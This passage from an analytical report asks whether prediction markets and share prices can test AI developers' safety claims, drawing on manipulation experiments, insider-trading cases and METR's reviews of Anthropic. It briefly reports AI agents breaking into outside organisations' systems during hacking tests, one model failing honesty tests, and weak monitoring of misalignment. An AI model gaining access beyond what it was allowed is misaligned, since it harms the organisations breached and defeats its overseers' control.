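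A bet on a developer's own risk rating would settle sooner, but it would only show whether traders can predict what the developer will say. AI Digest's question about OpenAI's biological and chemical risk rating had this problem.

Outside testers can check safeguards quickly, as the British and American government institutes did within a week of Kimi K3's launch. Real incidents can take much longer to emerge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models were supposed to be offline, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found the fourth, from January, in transcripts the first search had missed.

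Suppose traders had bet on whether Claude would break into an outside system in the first quarter of 2026. The contract would have expired with no known incident, and those who bet on "no" would have been paid months before anyone knew they were wrong. Anthropic later extended its search, which no trader could have run, to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

Some commitments are easier to check. In September, Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment, and by 15 October it had begun giving METR access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A bet on that promise could have settled in about a month, and METR could have confirmed the result. A promise not to begin training before January is harder to verify, because outsiders can't see when a training run starts.

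Companies also rewrite their promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the criticism that Anthropic's revised safety policy dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A contract on the original commitment would have needed a rule for whether withdrawing the commitment counted as breaking it.

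### Harm that shareholders do not pay for

Even traders who doubt a safety claim may have little reason to sell the developer's shares, because shareholders bear only part of the harm from an accident:

fall in share value = increase in the chance of an accident × shareholders' loss if it happens

Suppose a developer is worth $1.3 trillion and has $130 billion in cash, about what Anthropic held before its share offering (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The developer says its new model has a 0.1% chance of causing an accident that would do $5 trillion of damage, nearly all of it to other people. Traders conclude that the chance is 1%.

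The expected harm is then $45 billion greater than under the developer's figure. But if courts took all the company's cash and left the business otherwise intact, shareholders' expected loss would rise by only $1.17 billion, or 0.09% of the company's value. With daily noise of 1.9%, researchers would need about 3,500 comparable events for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

If the accident instead destroyed the company, shareholders could lose no more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss would rise by $11.7 billion, or 0.9% of the company's value. That is large enough to matter to investors, but about three-quarters of the additional expected harm would still not affect the share price.

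Traders also get little feedback about rare disasters. The chance of going ten years without an accident is 99% if the annual risk is 0.1%, and 90% if it is 1%. Ten accident-free years therefore favour the lower risk estimate by a factor of only 1.1. Matching the factor of 17 from the news in the earlier leaderboard example would take more than 300 such years.

Another problem is that the price of a contract on an accident within a year could overstate a small risk. Someone who is sure that nothing will happen can buy "no" at 99 cents and collect a dollar a year later, a return of about 1%. If a savings account pays more, they have little reason to make the trade. The price of "yes" can therefore stay at 1 cent even if most traders think the chance is 0.1%.

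Nobody could collect on a contract that paid a dollar if AI caused human extinction. Such a contract would be almost worthless even to someone who thought extinction likely, so a low price would reveal nothing about the risk. (The argument about interest rates in the previous section avoids this problem because it depends on what people do with their money beforehand.)

One solution is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. But the bet is also a loan at a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year, so its terms depend on how much each person values having money now and whether Caplan trusts Yudkowsky to repay it, as well as on their beliefs about AI.

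Forecasters can give an opinion without having to collect a payout. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median domain expert put it at 3%. The organizers could not wait for the outcome, so they partly rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. That encourages people to think about others' reasoning, but it rewards agreement rather than accuracy. The two groups did about equally well on the tournament's questions that had answers by 2025, so their records do not show which estimate of extinction risk to believe.

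### When a safety failure is expensive

The liability argument is weaker for failures that drive away customers, provoke regulators or delay a product. In its prospectus, the document it had to file before selling shares, Anthropic warns that its safety measures may not keep up with its models, which could lead to incidents, government intervention and damage to its reputation. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages describe risks to the business, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the warnings include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

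The length of these warnings is weak evidence that investors will watch safety closely, because companies have to disclose risks and a long list can help them defend themselves if shareholders sue. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus considerably understated the danger. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that it contained little about the risks to people other than investors.

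Better evidence comes from failures in other industries. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value, or $1.65 billion, within two days of announcing a security breach. Shares in companies that sold security products rose by an average of 1.36%.

The loss can be much larger when a failure takes a product off the market. On 30 September 2004, Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial found it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck's shares fell by about 27% that day, reducing its value by roughly $27 billion. Three years later, the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the resulting lawsuits. This was much less than the fall in its value, so investors were probably worried about lost sales and Merck's reputation as well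 as damages.

A trial in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking another painkiller. Merck argued that the other drug had protected its users. The size of the fall in Merck's share price in 2004 suggests that many investors had accepted this account, or at least had not expected the company to withdraw Vioxx.

These losses measure what a failure costs once it is public. To expose an overstated safety claim, a share price has to move earlier, when traders only think a failure has become more likely. Suppose they raise their estimate of the chance of failure by ten percentage points. If the failure would cost 2.1% of the company's value, the shares should fall by 0.21%, and researchers would need about 640 similar cases to detect the effect reliably. If it would cost 27%, as at Merck, the shares should fall by 2.7%, and four cases would be enough.

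Anthropic depends on Claude much more than Merck depended on Vioxx, so its shares could in principle respond to doubts about safety. They are most likely to respond when the suspected problem could force the company to withdraw a model. A single fall of 2.7% would still be hard to interpret, because it is only 1.4 times the daily noise assumed here.

### The events of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI said on 18 August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The break-in therefore harmed OpenAI, and the earlier finding that companies lose an average of 5.25% of their value when they announce a product delay suggests investors could have cared. But OpenAI had no listed shares, and its pre-IPO futures were too unreliable to measure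 the effect. The launch of Kimi K3 also affected those futures in the same month. A fall in Microsoft's shares would be hard to interpret too, because its stake in OpenAI is a small part of its business.

In September, OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). OpenAI's own tests had found the problem, so there was no overstated claim for traders to catch. A contract on the release date would have paid the same if OpenAI had postponed the model over a chip shortage.

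California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit came during a broad fall in technology shares. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite index fell 17.9% and Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November, with Nvidia falling 14% on 20 November. Even if OpenAI had been listed, the lawsuit's effect on its share price would have been hard to separate from the effect of the wider fall.

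OpenAI's fundraising roughly indicates what investors thought the company was worth. Between September and 1 December, OpenAI cut the valuation it sought by about 11%. The cancelled release and California's lawsuit both fell in that period, but the fall in technology shares could explain the whole cut, so the cut doesn't show how investors judged OpenAI's safety claims.

Anthropic's listing provided a share price, but too late to measure how investors responded to some of the strongest criticism. Days before trading began on 19 November, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Constantin reported that the shares then opened 34% above their offer price. There was no earlier share price to compare with, and the higher opening price does not show that investors had examined the criticism and rejected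 it.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the open, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), and closed up 15.86%. Traders would have had reason to sell if they had suspected that the company was hiding a serious problem.

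The article *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) reports that Anthropic's value rose by $190 billion in a day. It cites the view that stronger safety measures had increased trust in the company, but also mentions investors looking for a bargain after the shares fell below their offer price the week before.

The rise in Anthropic's shares had another possible explanation, unrelated to the delay. Rumours had spread over the weekend that the company had found a way to defeat widely used encryption, and Reuters reported on Monday that it was planning an announcement about the security of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, attributes most of the rise to these reports. Shares in security companies also jumped, which a six-week training delay at Anthropic would not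 obviously cause. Cloudflare rose 11.9% and Palo Alto Networks 10.1%, while the Nasdaq Composite gained 1.45%.

Anthropic's shares had also risen the previous Friday, before Amodei's announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). An event study could do little to separate these influences, because the shares had traded for only six days before the announcement, far too few to estimate how they normally move with the market, and the encryption news arrived on the same day.

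Even without that news, a rise would have had several possible explanations. Investors might have believed that the delay would make the model safer, or thought six weeks too short to matter. They might also have hoped that the regulations Amodei proposed in the same essay would slow Anthropic's competitors. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors accepted Anthropic's safety claims.

### What METR could see

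In October, METR directly assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

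The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A trader who read everything published would not have seen the examples, and a change in share price could not have distinguished traders' views of the conclusion about risk from their views of the reasons for it.

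The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had wider access for its next assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. A single bet on whether the models were "safe" would have hidden this difference.

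METR (2026) had made a similar distinction in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed, and had counted a missing answer as negative. METR accepted the conclusion largely because of later evidence, including its own tests. A contract that paid according to METR's overall conclusion would have rewarded people who trusted Anthropic, even though the report's argument was weak.

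Outsiders still could not check all of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could help other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected its findings, but readers had to trust its judgement of the missing material. METR thought much of this material had more than one plausible interpretation.

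The November reviews appeared two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, so there is no share price from before publication to compare with their findings. Future reviews could allow that comparison, although the people who know most about the evidence should not trade on it. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they assess. That protects their independence, but also means their private findings should not affect the share price until they publish.

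## Thin trading, biased prices and deliberate manipulation

A contract on an AI model can trade at a misleading price even if its rules are precise and its resolution source is reliable. If few people trade it, one buyer can move the price, and a better-informed trader may have too little to gain from correcting it.

### How trades set the price

Polymarket and Kalshi use order books, which list the prices at which traders have offered to buy and sell and the quantity offered at each price. Suppose the highest offer to buy "yes" is 49 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 51 cents. The 2-cent gap is the spread, and observers often read the midpoint, 50 cents, as an implied probability of 50%. If sellers have offered only 200 contracts at 51 cents and the next offer is at 56, an order to buy 300 contracts would raise the lowest selling price to 56 cents.

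Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, measured spreads in 600 Polymarket markets early in the year. The typical spread was about 2 cents for contracts near 50 cents and about 18% of the price for contracts below 10 cents. A trader who bought one of the contracts below 10 cents and immediately resold it would lose nearly a fifth of the stake.

Manifold uses an automated market maker, a program that is always willing to trade and sets its price by a formula. The basic version is the constant-product rule. The program holds a pool of "yes" and "no" shares, and the price depends on the balance between them:

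price of "yes" = "no" shares in the pool ÷ all shares in the pool

Each trade must leave the number of "yes" shares in the pool multiplied by the number of "no" shares unchanged. With 100 of each, the price of "yes" is 0.50 and the product is 10,000. Suppose a trader spends 10.55 units of currency on "yes". One "yes" and one "no" share together always pay 1, so the program can turn the money into 10.55 shares of each and add them to the pool, which then holds 110.55 of each. It then gives the trader "yes" shares until the product is back at 10,000, which leaves 90.45 "yes" shares in the pool. The trader receives 20.10 shares at an average price of 0.525, and the new price of "yes" is 110.55 ÷ 201, or 0.55.

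It therefore takes about 10.6 units to raise the price by five points. A pool ten times as large would require ten times as much. Larger moves cost more per point, and pushing the price from 0.50 to 0.90 would take 200 units. The formula lets a market operate with a few traders, but a small pool makes the price easy to push.

### What an informed trader can earn

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, estimated how much net buying or selling usually accompanied a five-point price change in 2024 and 2025. The median was $21,773 across all topics and $8,144 for technology. They could measure the relationship for only 43% of the contract sides they examined, so these figures are rough.

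Suppose a trader learns that a typical technology contract priced at 50 cents should be at 60. If it takes the same amount of money to move the price each further point, buying until the price reaches 60 would take about $16,300 and bring an expected profit of about $1,500. Artificial Analysis paid $2,437 to run its index on Kimi K3, so the profit would not cover a similar test. For a 20-point error, the expected profit would be about $5,800. A thin market can reward people who read a public leaderboard carefully, but it gives them little reason to pay for new evidence.

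### Accuracy by subject, time and size of trade

Thin trading would matter less if prices were accurate anyway. A market is well calibrated if contracts at 70 cents pay out about 70% of the time. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, tested this with 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, using the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds implied by the price

If prices are calibrated, a is 0 and b is 1. When a is near 0, prices are too close to 50 cents if b is above 1 and too extreme if b is below 1. The table gives Le's estimates of b on Kalshi for some of the periods before a contract closes.

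| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours | 2–7 days | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

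A week before closing, a political contract priced at 70 cents has about an 83% chance of paying out. Most other prices were more accurate, especially near closing. Accuracy varied with trade size mainly in politics. On Kalshi, b was 1.19 for political trades of a single contract and 1.74 for those of more than 100, so prices in the larger trades were less accurate. Le found no reliable difference by trade size on Polymarket.

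The study has no category for AI or technology. Technology launches fall into a large group of miscellaneous Polymarket contracts that Le did not analyse separately. If contracts on AI rankings followed the average pattern for contracts with more than a month to run (b = 1.32), a price of 70 cents would imply a probability of about 75%, but nobody has shown that they do.

Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, which examines whether money on Polymarket goes to contracts that are informative or merely popular. They ranked the 1,000 largest markets by attention, a combination of volume, number of transactions and number of traders. For the 679 with a clear outcome and a usable price, they compared the price a week before settlement with the final payment of $0 or $1. The price was within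 25 cents of the payment in 515 markets, which held 68% of the money. Only 19 markets had both high attention and a larger error, but they held 22% of the money, most of it in contracts on the 2024 presidential election.

However, markets score better on this measure when the question is easy. Donald Trump's contract traded at about 67 cents a week before the election, so it counts as uninformative, although 67% may have been a sensible forecast. Mancino and colleagues also warn that their result applies to the deepest markets. The markets they analysed averaged about $12 million in volume, four times the volume of the busiest contract on GPT-5's release date.

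### Overpriced long shots

Bettors on horse races have long tended to pay too much for longshots and too little for favourites, a pattern economists call the favourite-longshot bias. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for it in 588 million Polymarket trades. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar if held until the market settled, while purchases at 90 cents or more gained 0.8 cents.

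The size and even the direction of the bias depend on how researchers weight the contracts. The 19.3-cent loss gives more weight to contracts that attracted more money, and its margin of error includes zero. Long shots lost 6.3% when each contract counted equally, but gained 4.1% when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe grouped related contracts, such as those on the candidates in one election, and counted each group equally. Groups with many contracts tended to have worse returns. A contest over the best AI model is usually such a group, with one contract for each company and little chance for most of them.

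Their technology category comes closest in any of these studies to isolating AI contracts, but it covers only 1% of purchases and includes other kinds of technology. Buyers of long shots in that category lost 20.7% when each contract was weighted equally and 18.9% when each dollar was, though the second estimate could be due to chance. At those rates, a 5-cent contract would pay out about 4% of the time. That error is too small to change the scoring of any case in this report, but it is another reason to give little weight to a move from 2 cents to 4.

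The bias can also reverse. *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) found that favourites in daily temperature contracts were overpriced by about ten percentage points six hours before the day's peak temperature. Correcting prices in AI markets with a formula from another subject could therefore make them less accurate.

### Trades that carry no information

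High trading volume does not prove that many people have weighed the evidence. In wash trading, a person or group trades back and forth between accounts, which raises the recorded volume without anyone taking on real risk. Users of cryptocurrency exchanges often do this hoping to receive free tokens in proportion to their past activity. The research firm Chaos Labs estimated that wash trading made up about a third of the volume in Polymarket's 2024 presidential market, according to Fortune (2024).

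Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, developed a way to find such accounts from public records. Each account starts with a score equal to the share of its trading in markets where it closed its position. The method then updates the scores repeatedly until they settle:

new score = ½ × (starting score + average score of the account's trading partners)

An honest dealer that closes every position may start with a score of 1, but its score falls to 0.6 if its customers' scores average 0.2. Accounts that always close their positions and trade only with each other keep a score of 1.

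With this method, the researchers estimated that wash trading peaked at nearly 60% of Polymarket's volume in December 2024. Over three years it averaged about 25%, according to Gizmodo's *Study Finds Around a Quarter of Polymarket Trades Are Fake*. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) applies the same method to contracts on whether something will happen by a deadline and flags 13.8% of traded shares. Traders used this type of contract to bet on GPT-5's release.

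Dubach's estimate is much lower, with a median of 1% per market and a maximum of 22%. But Dubach counted only accounts that traded with themselves or reversed a trade with the same partner within about four minutes, and describes the result as a lower bound. Yash Kanoria, one of Sirolly's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading adds neither liquidity nor information. Real betting on GPT-5's release date may therefore have been well below the $3 million traded.

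### The cost of waiting

As with the earlier contract on an AI accident, a long wait for payment can keep the price of a worthless "yes" above zero. At 4% interest, a "no" that is certain to pay $1 in two years is worth $1 ÷ 1.04², or 92.5 cents, today, so "yes" can stay at 7.5 cents.

The same problem affects prices in the middle. A trader who puts the chance at 50% should pay at most 46 cents for either side, and so has no reason to trade while "yes" costs between 46 and 54 cents. This may be one reason why, as Le found, prices were often too close to 50 cents long before settlement. The problem shrinks if the exchange pays interest on traders' tied-up money, or if traders expect to sell at a better price before settlement.

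For most bets on model launches, waiting for the payout costs little. Someone who bought a contract on GPT-5's launch day and held it until the end of August gave up about a quarter of a cent of interest per dollar. The cost is higher for bets on safety claims, because an incident can take years to become public.

### An experiment on 817 markets

In all of these cases, prices can be wrong without anyone intending it. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested what happens when someone distorts prices on purpose in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, placing random bets on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024.

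Their theoretical model predicted that other traders would correct only part of the distortion. In a simulation with 11 traders whose beliefs were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the price was pushed from 0.50 to 0.55, and about 60% of that increase remained after prices settled. The correction was fuller when there were more traders or when they agreed more closely. There was no correction if traders took the price itself as the best available estimate.

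For the experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi selected 817 yes-or-no markets that had at least ten traders, were at least a week old and were not due to close within 30 days. They randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. They bought "yes" in the first group until the price rose by five percentage points, bought "no" in the second until it fell by five points, and placed no bets in the third. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days. Without their bets, average prices in the three groups should have moved in the same way, so any lasting gap was the result of those bets.

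| Time after the bet | Gap between the "yes" and "no" groups | Share of the original gap that had closed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | none |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The gap after 60 days was too large to be plausibly due to chance. Each bet cost at most 200 units of Manifold's play money, which users could buy for $2.

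The gap closed faster in some markets than in others. The next table shows how much of it had closed after a week in markets with and without each feature.

| Feature | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| The same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| More traders than the median market | 33% | 17% |
| More comments than the median market | 31% | 16% |
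| More total volume than the median market | 31% | 19% |

Only the difference for recent trading is significant at the 5% level, but all five are in the direction the model predicted. When Metaculus has a forecast, traders can compare the price with it, so they are less likely to assume that a sudden change reflects new information. Even among the quarter of markets with the most traders, only 37% of the gap closed within a week.

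Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test with real money after Manifold introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. From December 2024 to February 2025, they moved prices up or down by four points in 110 of these markets, at an average cost of $15.72. The initial eight-point gap between the two groups shrank substantially, apparently faster than in the first experiment, but prices in the markets they had pushed up were still higher on every day they recorded. They had complete data for only six days because Manifold shut the markets down.

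Many of the questions in the main experiment were about AI, but Rasooly and Rozzi do not report separate results for them. The average market had only 27 traders when the researchers placed their bets, so the experiment is a better guide to small AI contracts than to those with thousands of traders. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that distortions in large markets could last longer, because reversing them takes more money and other traders may assume that a big bet reflects inside knowledge.

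### The case that manipulators lose

Other economists have been much less worried. In a 2006 laboratory experiment, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter gave some traders a reason to push prices in a particular direction. Prices did not become less accurate, because the other traders allowed for the attempt. Hanson and Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator can even make prices more accurate. A manipulator who buys at an inflated price loses money, on average, to those who sell, and the prospect of that profit attracts other traders and gives them a reason to become better informed.

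The historical record gives this view some support. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied American election betting in the early twentieth century, when politicians sometimes bet on themselves to look more popular. They also placed 15 bets in two linked markets on the 2000 presidential election, and the prices soon recovered. Colin Camerer placed random bets at racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and their effect disappeared within roughly 20 minutes. In 2004 Wolfers and Zitzewitz concluded that attempts at manipulation had no lasting effect on prices.

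David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi examined the trades of one person who bet very heavily on the 2012 presidential election. The trader kept buying contracts on Mitt Romney and lost the money when Romney lost. The purchases looked like an attempt to make Romney seem more competitive, though the trader may have believed that Romney would win. The people on the other side of the trades profited, as Hanson and Oprea would predict, but that does not show that the price was accurate while the trader was buying. Rasooly and Rozzi make this objection to the historical studies in general, since nobody knows what the price would have been without the manipulator. They solved that problem in their own experiment with random assignment.

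The two bodies of evidence are compatible because the subsidy works only if other traders suspect that the price is wrong, have enough money to correct it and can find out what it should be. Horse-racing and election bettors had plenty of other information, whereas often nobody was paying attention to small Manifold markets.

Traders can also manipulate the event that decides the contract. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies this in short-term contracts on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise, where a trader can profit by trading the currency itself to move its price. By March 2026, people were trading $30 million to $40 million of these contracts a day. For AI contracts, the equivalent is distorting the Arena ranking, as discussed earlier.

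### What a launch week would cost

Suppose a developer wants a contract on its new model taking first place to trade at 60 cents throughout launch week, when other traders think it is worth 50. The table gives a rough estimate of the cost, using Ibrahim and Zaki's median for technology contracts and, as an example of a more prominent market, their median for the busiest fifth of the price jumps they analysed across all topics. If other traders undo half the rise, as they did within a week in Manifold markets with recent trading, the developer has to buy again once. If they undo all of it every day, the developer has to raise the price from 50 cents again each day.

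| | Typical technology contract | Prominent contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a five-point move | $8,144 | $56,927 |
| Money needed if half the rise is undone once | $24,000 | $171,000 |
| Expected loss in that case | $2,500 | $17,000 |
| Money needed if the whole rise is undone daily | $114,000 | $797,000 |
| Expected loss in that case | $10,000 | $70,000 |

The expected loss is much smaller than the money needed because the developer still owns contracts worth about 50 cents each. If the model missed first place, the developer would lose the whole stake. The estimate assumes that moving the price each further point costs the same, and it ignores spreads and fees. Ibrahim and Zaki also left the very busiest contracts out of their cost estimates, so those could cost more to move.

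A company that raises tens of billions of dollars could easily afford even the highest figure, but the money would probably buy little publicity. Ibrahim and Zaki searched for news articles that quoted Polymarket odds and found that only 0.68% of sudden price moves in technology markets led to a citation within seven days. Dividing the typical cost of a move by that rate gives $1.2 million of trading per citation. If the developer pushed the price once a day for seven days, and each push had the same independent chance of being cited, the chance of at least one citation would be about 5%. In prominent markets, where the rate was 6.93%, it would be about 40%.

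Ibrahim and Zaki found that journalists were more likely to quote odds after a sudden move in markets on politics, sports, finance and cryptocurrency, but not reliably so in markets on technology. They suggest that reporters already cover product announcements directly and have little need for betting odds, so a major developer can get that coverage without placing a bet. Their data end in 2025, however, and most of the partnerships that bring betting odds into news outlets such as CNN and *The Wall Street Journal* began at the very end of that year or later, so a developer's incentive to move the odds could change. They also counted only news articles, so they would have missed a developer posting a flattering price on social media.

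A rival could push the price down just as cheaply, since "yes" and "no" bets had similar effects in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment. An observer might then mistake the rival's bet for doubt about the developer's claim.

Holding up a price becomes far more expensive once strong evidence is public. Suppose a leaderboard puts a rival first and traders decide the developer's contract is worth only 15 cents. To keep the price at 60 cents, the developer would have to buy every contract anyone offered at that price. If it bought a million contracts, it would spend $600,000 and expect to lose $450,000. Manipulation is therefore cheapest before independent results appear, which is also the only time a fall in the price could count as early detection.

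## Insider trading: informative prices at a cost

An AI developer's employees are best placed to know whether its published benchmark scores are inflated, because they have seen the failed runs and internal tests that the developer left out of its launch post. If they bet against an overstated claim, its market price could fall before any outsider had evidence against it. But most of them have promised to keep that information confidential, and they would profit at the expense of traders who lack it, who may then stop trading.

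### What insiders have bet on

In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, announced the firing in an internal message, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the WIRED report. OpenAI confirmed that its policies forbid such trading but has not named the employee or described the trades.

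Other evidence about OpenAI comes from patterns in Polymarket's public trading records. The data company Unusual Whales flagged as suspicious 77 positions in 60 wallets (blockchain accounts) around OpenAI events since March 2023. It looked at features such as the account's age and trading history and the size of the bet. The table lists these suspicions alongside the dismissal and the two criminal cases.

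| Case | Subject of the bets | Amount | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed OpenAI employee | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | OpenAI says the employee used confidential information |
| New wallet, November 2023 | Sam Altman's return as chief executive | Over $16,000 profit | The trades; the trader's identity is unknown |
| 13 new wallets, October 2025 | Launch of OpenAI's browser | $309,486 staked | The trades; the traders' identities are unknown |
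| Four accounts, December 2025 | Release of a new OpenAI model by 13 December | Over $13,000 profit | The trades; the traders' identities are unknown |
| Google engineer | Google's search rankings for 2025 | $1.2 million profit | Criminal charges; no verdict |
| American soldier | Military action in Venezuela | Over $400,000 profit | Criminal charges; on trial |

The browser bets are the most striking of the OpenAI trades. All 13 wallets were new and bet within 40 hours of the launch. By Ibrahim and Zaki's estimates, $309,486 would move even a prominent contract by about 27 points. But rumours of a launch also attract new customers, and the 13 wallets include only those that backed the right outcome, so a fair test would also count the new wallets that backed the wrong one.

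The bets on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025, are weaker evidence. The news site The Information found that four accounts had profited from them, but people without inside information can predict a launch too. For example, traders predicted GPT-5.5's release date after a public leak from OpenAI's software.

No publicly known insider trade was a bet on whether a developer's claim was true. Insiders had few chances to make such a bet, because almost all the money is in contracts on dates and rankings. The ranking contract on GPT-5 came closest. Some people at Arena, and perhaps at OpenAI, could have seen the unadjusted ratings before the launch. If any of them traded on what they saw, they did not trade enough to correct the price, which still favoured OpenAI.

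### The Google engineer and the soldier

On 27 May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Google software engineer Michele Spagnuolo with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, filed a civil case the same day. Both cases concern contracts on which people would lead Google's 2025 "Year in Search" list. Spagnuolo allegedly bought at least 23 positions with near-perfect accuracy, according to Carlton Fields' *DOJ and CFTC Run New Routes to Pursue Insider Trading Case on Polymarket*.

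The alleged trades followed Google's internal data as it changed. Grantham-Philips (2026) reports in *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* that Spagnuolo first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar, then switched to the singer D4vd when the data put him ahead. According to prosecutors, most traders gave D4vd almost no chance at the time. Google said that Spagnuolo had used a tool available to all its employees, so many other employees could have placed the same bets.

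Allyn (2026) reports in *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* that, before Google published the list, users of the chat service Discord were advising each other to copy the bets of "AlphaRaccoon", the account that prosecutors attribute to Spagnuolo. These users were learning from the account's record, without seeing any of Google's data.

On 2 September, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. According to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), their main arguments were that the contracts were ordinary bets, that American law did not apply to an Italian living in Zurich who used a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

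The soldier, Gannon Van Dyke, allegedly helped plan the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Prosecutors say Van Dyke spent $33,934 on related contracts and made more than $400,000, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026). Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began on 7 December.

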